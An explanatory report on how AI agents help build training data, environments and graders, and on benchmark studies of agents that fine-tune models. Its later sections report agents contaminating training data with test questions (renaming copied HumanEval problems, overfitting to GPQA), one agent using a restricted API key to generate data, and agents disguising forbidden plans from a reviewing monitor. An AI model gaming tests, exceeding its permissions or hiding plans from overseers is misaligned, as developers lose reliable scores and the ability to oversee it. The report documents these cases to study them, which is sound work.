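# AI agents in AI development: collecting data, building training environments and dealing with suppliers

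## What data and environment work consists of

AI developers train language models partly on examples to imitate and partly on tasks to practise. Data and environment work covers collecting and cleaning the examples, building the simulated software in which a model practises, writing the tasks and the tests that score them, recruiting people who know the subject, and buying whatever the developer doesn't make itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop that a Georgetown University think tank hosted in July 2025, lists building simulation environments and collecting datasets among a research engineer's ordinary duties, along with writing experiment code and fixing bugs.

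Developers can give some of this work to an *agent*, a language model that works towards a goal over many steps using tools such as a terminal, a browser or email. The model in training is often learning to be a better agent, and an existing agent may help build its training material.

### Teaching a model to file expenses

Suppose a developer finds that its model is bad at expense reports. Users upload a folder of receipts and ask for a claim, but the model wrongly includes wine and omits a taxi fare. Barber and Denain's interview study, which the research institute Epoch AI published in January 2026, gives filing an expense report as an example of the office work on which AI companies increasingly want to train models.

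The team first needs example receipts (photographed, creased and in several languages), expense policies from different kinds of company, and finished reports that an accountant would sign. Real receipts carry names and card numbers, so the team may ask a model to invent some receipts. These are *synthetic data*, training examples written by a model instead of collected from people or records. A few hundred finished reports, each with a record of the steps that led to it, are enough to try *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. Here, the model learns to reproduce what the accountants did.

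To keep a half-trained model from filing thousands of claims in a live accounting system, engineers build a working copy for it to practise in, with a login page, a claim form, an upload button and a database of invented employees and trips. The copy and the model's means of using it make up the *environment*, the software setting that comprises the actions a model can take during training and everything those actions affect. Here the actions are clicking, typing and opening files, and they affect the form, the database and the manager's approval queue. Engineers often deliver an environment as a Docker container, a package containing a program and everything it needs to run, so that they can start many identical copies at once and throw each away after use.

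The copy also needs tasks. A *task* is an instruction for the model to carry out in the environment, together with a *grader*, which is the test, program or model that decides whether, or how well, the model did so. For example, the instruction might be "File the expenses for Dana's trip to Lyon. The receipts are in her folder." The folder holds a train ticket, a hotel bill, a taxi receipt and a restaurant bill for €46, including €12 for wine. Another folder holds the company's expense policy, which excludes alcohol. When the model stops, the grader checks the database for a single claim addressed to Dana's manager, with four lines and the meal entered at €34. A program can check all of this, but it can't easily check whether a note explaining a late claim is convincing. For that, the developer may use a second language model, which marks the note against criteria that an accountant has written.

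One copy of an office application can support hundreds of tasks, according to Barber and Denain, whereas each coding task more often has its own environment because a code repository is easy to set up. So the developer wants several hundred varied expense tasks for its one copy, such as mileage, lost receipts, a bill split between two departments, and a claim that the model should refuse. Engineers can build the copy, but few know what an auditor would object to, so the developer recruits accountants to write tasks and check one another's. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting matter more than machine-learning skill for writing tasks.

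*The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, suggests that each skill a model acquires requires at least hundreds of human experts. This is a commentator's estimate, not a count. The specialities can be narrow, and the essay mentions data firms' job advertisements for people who turn old documents into polished Word files. A developer that lacks the experts, or has no engineers to spare, can go to a *supplier*, an outside company that sells data, environments, tasks or expert labour.

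In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Some practitioners call each container with its one task an environment, while others use the word for a whole collection. In older reinforcement learning theory, the environment includes the scoring rule, and a task is just a starting situation.

### One training step

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. An *attempt* is one complete try at one task, often called a rollout in papers.

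Say the model makes eight attempts at the Lyon task, each in a fresh copy of the environment. In five it claims the full €46 for dinner. In one it fills in the form correctly but never presses "submit". In the last two it opens the policy folder, leaves out the wine and files a correct claim. The grader gives the last two attempts 1 and the other six 0. The *pass rate*, the share of attempts at a task that the grader accepts, is 2 in 8, or 25%.

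A common method for the next part, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct claim gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the steps in the two correct attempts more probable and those in the six failures less probable. The model opened the policy folder in the attempts that passed, so it becomes more likely to do so next time, even though nobody has told it that the policy excludes alcohol.

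If all eight attempts had failed, or all eight had passed, every score would have equalled the average, so every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task. Developers therefore look for tasks that the current model solves only some of the time. They also need many attempts at each task, hundreds to thousands according to *The sample efficiency black hole*.

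Training updates the model based on its score, regardless of how the model got it. Suppose the grader had checked only the total. A model that entered a single line, "trip", with the right sum would have passed, and training would have strengthened that habit. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called *reward hacking*. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently said that resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality in a task.

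The developer can also use the same tasks for fine-tuning, by saving the correct attempts and training on them, or hold some tasks back to test finished models. An employee at one start-up said requests for training environments were ten to twenty times as common as requests for tests. Fine-tuning needs only one good attempt at a task, whereas reinforcement learning needs a grader that developers can trust and a group of attempts with different scores. One founder said companies behind the leaders lean towards fine-tuning because reinforcement learning is hard to get running at large scale. Suppliers often can't tell whether customers use what they buy for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or testing.

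### Who does the work today

Most of what outsiders know about this trade comes from interviews, because developers publish little. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment start-ups, leading laboratories and "neolabs", which are younger model developers such as Cursor, the maker of a coding tool. Nine spoke to them and nine answered in writing, while four more people provided only a sanity check. The interviewees are anonymous, and some of them sell environments, which gives them a reason to call the work vital and difficult. The study is good evidence of how people in the trade operate and what they worry about, but not of how common any practice is.

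The developers' own teams do part of the work. Many start-ups specialise in building environments for software engineering, computer use, mathematics and finance. Older firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which built their businesses on hand-labelled data, now sell environments as well. These older firms mostly provide staff. If a developer needs forty accountants by next month, such a firm can find them sooner than the developer's own recruiters could.

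Makers of business software are another source, because they know the unusual details of their own products. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, whose software biologists use, and OpenAI has partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think such partners likely help to make environments or tasks, though they don't know the terms. Other companies try to keep agents out. Amazon has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

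The expense-report developer could use all of these at once: its own engineers to build the copy, a labour firm to supply the accountants, a start-up to make two hundred extra tasks (which mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each), and the maker of the expense software to advise on how it behaves. Developers buy for speed, staff and knowledge of the product. They build their own to avoid paying the supplier's margin and to protect secrets. An order for three hundred expense tasks lets a supplier guess what the next model will be good at, and the supplier may also sell to the developer's rivals. In some fields, most obviously AI research, the developer is also the best expert available. Cursor can make tasks from its own users' data. One founder had seen "substantially more in-housing" recently.

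The main operational difficulty Barber and Denain report is keeping quality up as quantity grows, whoever does the work. One founder called this the number one bottleneck and said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality is hard. Another said that the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard was holding back the company's revenue. The second claim is somewhat credible because a seller gains little by admitting that it can't fill orders.

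In the expense case, one careful engineer can read twenty tasks in an afternoon. But when thirty accountants write five hundred tasks, someone has to notice that one writer misread the alcohol rule, two others reused the same receipts, and a fourth pasted in chatbot output. A researcher at a neolab raised this last concern, asking how a manager can be sure that contractors "aren't just using LLMs".

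### Epoch AI's task list and its automation scale

Measuring how much of this work agents have taken over requires a list of the tasks involved. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) is a first attempt at one. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks and that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's own entry for computer researchers is too coarse for this purpose. Its first item, analysing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", could describe nearly anything they do.

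Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled over sixty tasks from the literature and from brainstorming, and sorted them into six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses the list to sort the work of the company's own agents, glosses the categories roughly as follows:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
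- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and other people's work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

Most of the expense-report project belongs under Build. Choosing expense reports as a target falls under Decide, and reading failed attempts to see what went wrong is closer to Analyze. Recruiting the accountants and contracting with a supplier are harder to place because neither has a heading of its own. Toner and colleagues similarly separate the core of AI research and development, which is running experiments and training systems, from the wider functions an organisation needs, such as raising money, hiring, and buying or renting hardware. A company could therefore report that its research tasks are highly automated while people still did nearly all of its hiring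 and purchasing.

Epoch AI gives each task an *automation level* from 0 to 5. The examples in the table all concern one job, writing a batch of expense-report tasks, and do not come from Epoch AI.

| Level | Epoch AI's description, in brief | Example: writing expense-report tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | An accountant writes every task by hand from a company's travel policy |
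| 1, marginal | Occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text; the work itself doesn't change | The accountant asks a model which travel costs firms usually cap, then writes the tasks alone |
| 2, assists | Real speed-ups on parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything | A model drafts the fake receipts; the accountant picks each situation, writes the correct answer and checks every line |
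| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a human makes the calls and joins the pieces | An engineer orders twenty tasks on foreign currency; an agent writes them with their graders; the engineer decides which to keep and fits them into the environment |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects and approves | An engineer asks for three hundred travel tasks that the model sometimes fails; an agent writes them, tries them out, drops the useless ones and submits the set for approval |
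| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent notices that the model mishandles mileage claims, writes and tests tasks to correct this, and adds them to the next training run |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is the most important one to look for in company reports. An engineer at level 3 still coordinates the project and sees each piece as it is added. At level 4 the engineer sees the request and the result, and how much of the work in between is checked depends on how diligent the engineer is.

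Epoch AI's writers assigned the levels from their own sense of what current systems do, and they call the exercise quite subjective. They also concede that a list of human work may mislead if AI systems come to make progress in other ways. For instance, agents that share information directly may not need to write each other summary memos. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an estimate of how much of the company's research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this estimate uses Epoch AI's levels and that Anthropic found no measured area of its work at level 5.

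An automation level records who did the work, not how well it was done. An agent could operate at level 4 and still produce three hundred bad tasks.

### Producing, judging and committing

In compiling its list, Epoch AI split any task whose parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. "Make expense-report tasks" should be split in the same way. Claims about agents in data work tend to merge three questions: whether an agent can produce the item, whether it can tell if the item is good, and whether it may make commitments to outsiders on the company's behalf.

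At the CSET workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself. Toner and colleagues report this as an anecdote and don't say how many of the environments were usable. A stricter measure is the *autonomous success rate*, the share of assigned tasks that an agent completes without human intervention. OpenAI reported a rate of 29% for building training and evaluation environments, according to a Russian press account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two reports are compatible, because a tool that fails most of the time can still produce many environments if someone can pick out the sound ones.

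That selection takes judgement, and there is more reason to doubt that agents can do it well. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people who need a copy of a website have a model write one quickly and get something buggy and useless, so many bad environments are now in circulation. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, which classed creating a dataset among the tasks that are easier to automate but found the prospects for improving one unclear. Those interviews predate today's agents by two years, so they are poor evidence of current ability. The distinction between the two tasks holds up better, because creating a dataset requires an agent to produce items of the right form, while improving one requires it to know which items are doing harm.

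In the expense case, suppose Dana was dining with a client, and the agent writing the Lyon task misses a clause in the policy that allows wine when a client is at the table. The task would look fine, because the receipts are legible, the grader runs, and some attempts pass while others fail. But it would train the model to misapply the policy. If the same agent reviews the task, it could easily misread the clause again, and an accountant would have to go back to the policy to find the fault. Toner and colleagues note that developers use language models as judges on a massive scale, to filter training data and grade solutions. How well models judge depends on the item and on whether there is something more reliable to check it against.

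Expense reports are among the easier cases, because most disputes can be settled by checking a policy and a database. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to make datasets, argues in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* that most work depends too heavily on its context to fit into a gradable environment. Even with a record of one person doing the job well, he says, it is hard to know whether a different approach would have turned out better or worse. Ho sells a product meant to address this problem, so his claim deserves some skepticism. But the difficulty is real for work such as negotiations or management decisions, where nobody can see how the alternatives would have turned out.

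An agent that deals with suppliers needs the authority to commit the company as well as the skill to do the work. Say an agent has compared samples from three suppliers, chosen one and drafted a sensible order for two hundred tasks. If it sends the order, the developer may owe money, and the supplier learns something about the next model. If the agent has promised an accountant a month's work, the accountant may turn down another job. Undoing a signed order or a disclosed plan requires the other side's cooperation, whereas the developer can easily delete a bad task itself. A company might reasonably let an agent write environments on its own but require a person to approve any email to a supplier, or it might give the agent a small budget and a list of approved firms. A high success rate at building environments would not show which of these policies is prudent.

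## Collecting and preparing training data

Once a developer knows that its model files bad expense claims, it needs examples of good ones. Someone has to work out what the model lacks, look for existing data, check the right to use it, convert and clean it, and remove any questions that also appear in the tests that will later measure the model. Synthetic data can fill the gaps. The team then trains a small model on the data to see whether it helps. Agents can do part of every step, and in one line of research they do most of the sequence without help.

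*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a *base model*, a language model that has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The agent also gets a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a processor for AI training. It gets no training data or starter code, so it must find or make its own examples, train the base model on them and submit the result. In one recorded run that covers several of these steps, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, for HumanEval, a test in which a model completes short Python functions from descriptions.

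### Working out what to look for, and finding it

"Bad at expense reports" is too vague to guide a search for training data. An agent can read several hundred failed claims overnight and sort them by apparent cause. It might find that the model misread dates on foreign receipts in 60 claims, ignored the alcohol rule in 45, and failed ten because the upload button in the practice copy of the expense software was broken. A person then decides which causes are worth collecting data for. The broken button only needs to be fixed, and a rare mistake may deserve more attention than a common one if it costs customers more money.

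If the diagnosis is wrong, the new data looks fine but the failures continue. For example, a model might read foreign dates correctly but enter them into an American form with the day and month reversed. Ten thousand more Italian receipts won't help, because the model can already read the dates. PostTrainBench doesn't test diagnosis, because the organisers specify the target.

Opus 4.5 searched for a well-known collection of coding exercises by name. That works for famous datasets, which a model has read about in training, but it is little evidence of how an agent would find an obscure one, such as scanned taxi receipts on a university server in Porto.

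Researchers have built tests that cover only dataset search, mostly on scientific catalogues. The largest appears in *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026), with 21,272 requests over a catalogue of 8,058 NASA datasets. A language model wrote each request from the abstract of a published paper, and the right answers are the datasets that the paper cited, 2.24 of them on average. This method is easy to scale, but it marks an agent wrong for finding a suitable dataset that the scientists happened not to use. *Scientific Data Skills* (2026) partly avoids this problem by having people review every request. Its final test has 104 requests with one verified dataset each. All 120 original requests were meant to have a single answer, but the reviewers threw out 16 as ambiguous. The 58 requests in *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (2026) are vaguer and more lifelike,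 since crowd workers wrote them as short keyword searches such as "air quality baltimore".

These tests score the agent on the datasets it retrieves. Developers want data that improves a model, and a dataset can match a request perfectly but contain nothing new for the model to learn. In Owen's 2024 interviews, AI researchers suggested the more demanding test of having an agent repeatedly improve a dataset and measuring the accuracy of a model trained on it. PostTrainBench comes close to this test.

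A person also has to decide when to stop searching and pay for data instead. An agent may report that no suitable data exists when it has only failed to find any. A simple way to check for this error is to include a request whose answer someone on the team already knows.

### Checking the right to use it

An agent can read a dataset's licence and the terms of the site that hosts it, then record the source, version and download date of each file. It can also notice conflicts, such as a dataset labelled for commercial use even though half its contents come from a site that forbids copying. The uploader chooses the label and may not own the material. Synthetic datasets can have a similar problem if the company whose model wrote the examples restricts the use of its output for training other models.

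A person with the authority to take legal risks should decide whether to accept a doubtful licence, usually on a lawyer's advice. Mistakes are hard to notice because data works equally well in training whether or not the developer is allowed to use it. The first sign may be a letter from the owner months later. The developer can then delete the files, but may have to retrain a finished model to remove their influence.

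Tests of agents don't measure whether they comply with data licences. An agent could ignore licences and still rank first on PostTrainBench, whose rules forbid only training on the test questions, tampering with the scoring software and using a different model from the one supplied. Its organisers describe these rules as the minimum needed to keep the results valid.

### Converting and cleaning

Datasets arrive in dozens of formats. One has a column of questions and a column of answers, another has whole conversations, and a third has scanned pages. An agent writes a short program to convert them all to the format used for training, and agents are good at this sort of programming.

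Much of the early gain from collecting training data comes from teaching a model to present its answers properly. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the base models in PostTrainBench, scores 8.5% on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, where guessing would yield 25%. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, regardless of what they know. They expect that an agent can raise the benchmark's average from 7.5% to around 30% just by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers.

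Conversion errors can go unnoticed. If a program shifts one column by a row, every receipt gets its neighbour's total, and training still runs without an error. Somebody should read thirty randomly chosen converted examples, which takes ten minutes.

The next job is removing duplicates. A program can easily find exact copies, and it finds near-copies by counting how many short runs of words two items share. Duplicates matter because a receipt that appears fifty times has fifty times the weight in training, and the model may memorise it. They also make later checks unreliable if one copy is in the training set and another is in the set the team uses to measure progress. A person has to decide how similar two items must be to count as duplicates. Two bills from the same hotel chain share nearly all their words, so a strict filter would delete every hotel bill but one. The model would then do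 well on restaurant receipts and badly on hotel bills, for no obvious reason.

Agents also filter data for quality, for instance by dropping receipts whose lines don't add up to the total. But a model that checks expenses needs some bad receipts in its training data so that it learns to flag them. Someone who knows the job should set the criteria for rejecting data.

### Keeping test questions out

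*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in training data, and it inflates test scores. It often happens by accident, because people copy test questions onto websites and into new datasets. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* reports a controlled experiment in which researchers planted five copies of mathematics and coding test questions in the first 2 billion tokens (word fragments) of a 25-billion-token training set. Scores jumped above those of clean models, but the advantage shrank as training on clean text continued. Contamination during fine-tuning is probably a bigger problem, because little or no further training follows to reduce its effect.

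Before training in the HumanEval run, Opus 4.5 wrote a filter to catch any example that defined a function with the same name as one in the test. But the filter covered about 70 names, while the agent later measured itself on 150 HumanEval problems, and a copied problem with a new function name would have passed. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems and added "_custom" to their function names, leaving the logic, descriptions and test cases identical.

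The agents in PostTrainBench generally knew the rule and often repeated it to themselves. A language model audited each run's code and data and still raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of these flags in 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received none.

Some of these cases were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to GPQA. Others look more like careless mistakes. The questions of BFCL, a test of whether a model can write correct calls to software tools, are on a public site in a subset labelled "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max relied on that label and trained three of the four base models on them. Opus 4.6 loaded a public collection of coding exercises that contains problems derived from HumanEval, although the collection's name doesn't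 indicate this.

The hardest cases to judge are those in which agents studied the test without copying it. Opus 4.6 looked up, by number, which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the scoring files of HealthBench, a test of health advice, and matched its data to their themes and marking criteria. Developers want an agent to study failures and write examples to address them at the start of the job, but this is a problem when the same questions decide the final score. A team can prevent this by keeping one set of questions for the agent to study and another that it never sees.

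Rank and colleagues think more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. The evidence for this is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. Several agents made detection easy by stating in their comments what they were doing, which is worrying because later agents may not do the same.

The usual sign of contamination is a gap between a model's scores on similar tests. If the expense model gets 95% on the developer's old set of claims and 60% on claims that accountants wrote last week, the old set has probably leaked into the training data.

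### Filling gaps with synthetic data

When no suitable data exists, a developer can pay experts to write examples, which creates management problems, or have a model write them. For example, an agent can invent a thousand trips overnight, with receipts in six languages and a correct expense claim for each.

How far synthetic examples can be trusted depends on how much of them a program can check. A program can recompute a total, convert a currency or run code against its tests, and discard whatever fails. A second model or a person still has to judge invented explanations for lost receipts. Synthetic examples can also be too similar. Invented taxi fares might all be round numbers, for instance, and a model trained on them may mishandle €17.35. Developers can detect this by setting aside a few hundred real receipts for testing, because the model will do noticeably worse on them than on synthetic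 ones.

Someone must also decide which models may write the data. PostTrainBench gave agents a key to OpenAI's service and allowed them to use it only for scoring. About two and a half hours into a run on creative writing, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate synthetic data with the key and switched to public datasets. Around the seventh hour, after several failed training attempts, it considered using the key to make 200 to 500 synthetic examples and went ahead. According to the paper, the restriction had probably dropped out of the agent's context. If so, a firmer instruction at the start would have done little good. A key that worked only with the scoring program would have prevented the problem.

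Newer systems give the agent a more structured way of writing data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes ANDES, in which diagnostic reports on the model guide what the agent generates next. GLM-4.7, an open model that produced no improvement over the untrained base models in Rank and colleagues' test, reached 33.4% on PostTrainBench with ANDES, according to a table in *TrainExplorer* (2026). The two set-ups differ in more than synthetic data, so the whole gain shouldn't be credited to it. But the size of the gain suggests that poor working methods limited the agent at least as much as a lack of ability did.

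### Training a small model to see whether the data helped

The most direct way to check a dataset is to train two copies of a small model, one with the new data and one without, and compare them on questions neither has seen. Agents can run such experiments end to end. In the HumanEval run, Opus 4.5 began with 203,178 examples and badly underestimated the training time. After nearly six hours, training was 38% complete, with nine hours left. The agent cut the set to 20,000 examples, finished training and fixed an error caused by a missing file. The trained model then solved 28.7% of the problems, up from none. A second round of training, with two passes through 30,000 examples, raised this to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

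Opus 4.5 added 10,000 examples and a second pass through them at the same time, so nobody can tell which produced the last improvement. *TrainExplorer* identifies changing the data and the training settings in the same experiment as a general weakness of agents that train models. These agents also tend to pick a familiar approach and keep adjusting it. Rank and colleagues found the same habit. Every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning and spent its effort revising the data and settings.

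The *TrainExplorer* system tries to correct both habits. A planning agent first lists candidate methods from a library of more than 300 papers. Then one agent proposes a single change to either the data or the training, another carries it out, and a third compares the results with those of the version before the change. On Qwen3-1.7B, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning and 34.2% without the one-change rule. These are the developers' own figures for a single base model, but one would expect the planning and the one-change rule to help, since both are ordinary good practice for human researchers.

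Chance can also mislead a team that judges its data from a single run. When Rank and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 three times on each BFCL task, its scores averaged 52.5%, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points. Given the same job, the agent sometimes produced an excellent model and sometimes a nearly useless one.

A person has to decide whether a gain on a small model justifies using the data on a large one. The large model may already have learned what the small one gained from the data, and this only becomes clear after the expensive training run.

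### How agents compare with the developers' own fine-tuning

PostTrainBench combines four base models with seven tests, for 28 separate jobs. The organisers compare the agents' models with the versions that the developers themselves trained to follow instructions. To get a single score, they average each test over the four models and then weight the tests:

weight of a test ∝ 1 ÷ (official model's score − base model's score)

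Competition mathematics counts roughly three times as much as BFCL because the official models gain about 27 points over the base models in mathematics, compared with about 83 on BFCL. If the auditing model flags a run for cheating, that run gets the base model's score, so the averages exclude any contamination the auditing model detected. The auditing model can miss cheating or flag runs that didn't cheat.

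The table gives percentages. The column for base models with examples shows how the same untrained models do when the prompt contains a few worked answers. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Rank and colleagues' March 2026 paper, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol and the TrainExplorer system come from *TrainExplorer*, published in November.

| Test | Base models | Base models with examples | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer system | Official models |
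|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Calls to software tools (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
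| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The agents' results in March were weak. Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average, but on four of the seven tests the models it trained did worse than untrained ones given a few examples in the prompt. Almost all of its overall lead over those untrained models came from one test, BFCL. The abstract of *PostTrainBench* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML gives a higher figure for the best agent, 27.9%, still only about half of the official score.

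By November, GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, had beaten the untrained models that were given examples on every test. It closed about two thirds of the gap between the base models and the official ones, while Opus 4.6 closed a little over a third. The TrainExplorer system scored higher still with GLM-5.2, which scored 31.7% in a general-purpose tool. TrainExplorer's developers tested it themselves, so its score calls for some caution, but their figures for older agents are close to those of Rank and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has 22.0% in one table and 21.6% in the other.

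On BFCL, the agents now beat the official models. They had already done so in individual cases by March, when GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The judge passed that run, but it would be worth checking again because the same agent had trained on BFCL's questions in other runs. The more important reason for caution about these wins is that Google trained its model to converse, write code, answer in many languages and refuse dangerous requests, while the agent spent its ten hours on a single skill. Epoch AI describes the overall score as a measure of broad competence in this kind of training. The score does cover 28 jobs, but each job produced a model trained for one test. No agent had to build one model that was good at all seven tests, a task in which data that helps with mathematics may harm creative writing.

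The remaining gap is largest in creative writing and competition mathematics. Rank and colleagues predicted that progress beyond about 30% would require harder methods, such as learning from a stronger model's output or reinforcement learning. Agents have now passed that level. It is unclear how much further they can get in ten hours on one processor, since the official models took thousands of hours of computing to train.

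### Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a larger experiment, with more time for the agents and tighter rules about data, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026). The agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. They proposed a method, assembled the data, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

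The agents couldn't train the model on test questions, examples that they or another leading model had written, or output from any model larger than the one in training. A second copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for violations before each training run. 74% of the methods used the target model's own answers as training data, including nearly all of the methods for sycophancy. In one recipe from the agents' shared notes, the agent writes two versions of a question, one neutral and one in which the user presses a mistaken opinion. It then trains the model to respond to the version with the opinion as it already responds to the neutral one. The correct answer comes from the model itself, so the agent needs no outside source.

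More data didn't improve the scores. When the experimenters separately restricted one run's choice of data and its choice of training objective (the quantity that training optimises), the objective mattered more. In one comparison, cutting off internet access made no detectable difference, but removing the initial literature survey lowered the score by nearly nine points. The experimenters tried each variation only once, so these findings are suggestive at best.

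A further test isolated the data work by letting Claude Sonnet 5 create training data but not change the training method. Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training, and tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best dataset had around 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets, and brought the early model's score in a simulated audit of its behaviour to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

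Chen and colleagues contrast the 2,400 examples with the hundreds of thousands or more in published training recipes for open models. That comparison makes the agent look better than it should, because the early Opus 4.8 had already learned from some alignment data and the agent chose its dataset using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through the extensive reinforcement learning used for commercial models. Even so, an agent that could only write data came within seven points of a company's full process on that measure, which is a stronger result than anything in PostTrainBench.

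The check for side effects was rather loose. Every method had to preserve the small models' general abilities, but the test could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning method made the model worse at following precise instructions on all ten behaviours, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. For example, a model trained to stop lying about receipts in expense reports could have passed even if it began ignoring the required date format.

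Cheating was rarer than in PostTrainBench. The monitors confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a test's format, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The lower rate doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is more honest than Opus 4.6, because any agent in PostTrainBench could download the test from the web. Here the agents never saw the test questions, because the operating system blocked access to the most important ones. The monitor was also the same model as the agents, so it might miss the same things.

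### Why the comparison with human researchers is limited

Anthropic's summary of the study reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers 20%. The gap is the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect one:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The human figure comes from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours to write down an idea. The experimenters then implemented the 30 ideas, trained the models and scored them. The best agent method won on all seven behaviours for which people submitted ideas.

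But the researchers never saw a result, whereas an agent that got a poor score could adjust the data and try again. The five agents produced around 150 scored methods for each behaviour, and Chen and colleagues point out that the best of 150 noisy measurements will look better than it is. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. An experienced researcher would presumably have noticed after one training run that the model had become worse at arithmetic, and added some ordinary examples to the data.

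The study compares a first draft with the best of many revisions, and does not present this as a direct contest. It is not known how the same researchers would have done with two days, a processor and a leaderboard. The study still provides decent evidence that trial and error by agents is cheap and effective when a good automatic score exists. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

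### Data that better agents don't open up

All these experiments used data that was free to download or that a model could write, but much of the data a developer would want can't be obtained in either of these ways.

Many websites publish a file listing the pages that automated visitors should not access. Some also block the visitors' network addresses or put the pages behind a login. An agent might get past these barriers by posing as a person, but the developer could not then safely admit to having the data. Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent concerns purchases, not training data, but it shows that a site's owner may go to court over what an agent does there. In the episode with the OpenAI key, too, the agent had the technical means to generate the data all along but did not have permission.

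An agent can find paid archives, such as a newspaper's back issues or a publisher's textbooks, read the catalogue and estimate from a sample how much the material would help. The owner still sets the price and decides whether a subscription to read includes the right to train, so the terms have to be negotiated.

The most useful data for the expense model is probably in other companies' accounting systems, which hold real claims, including the ones managers rejected, and the emails explaining why. Search engines don't list these records. They contain employees' names, trips and sometimes medical costs, and the companies have legal duties towards those employees. A company may also see no reason to help a software firm that sells to its competitors. Some of the knowledge was never recorded, because finance managers settled the matter over the phone.

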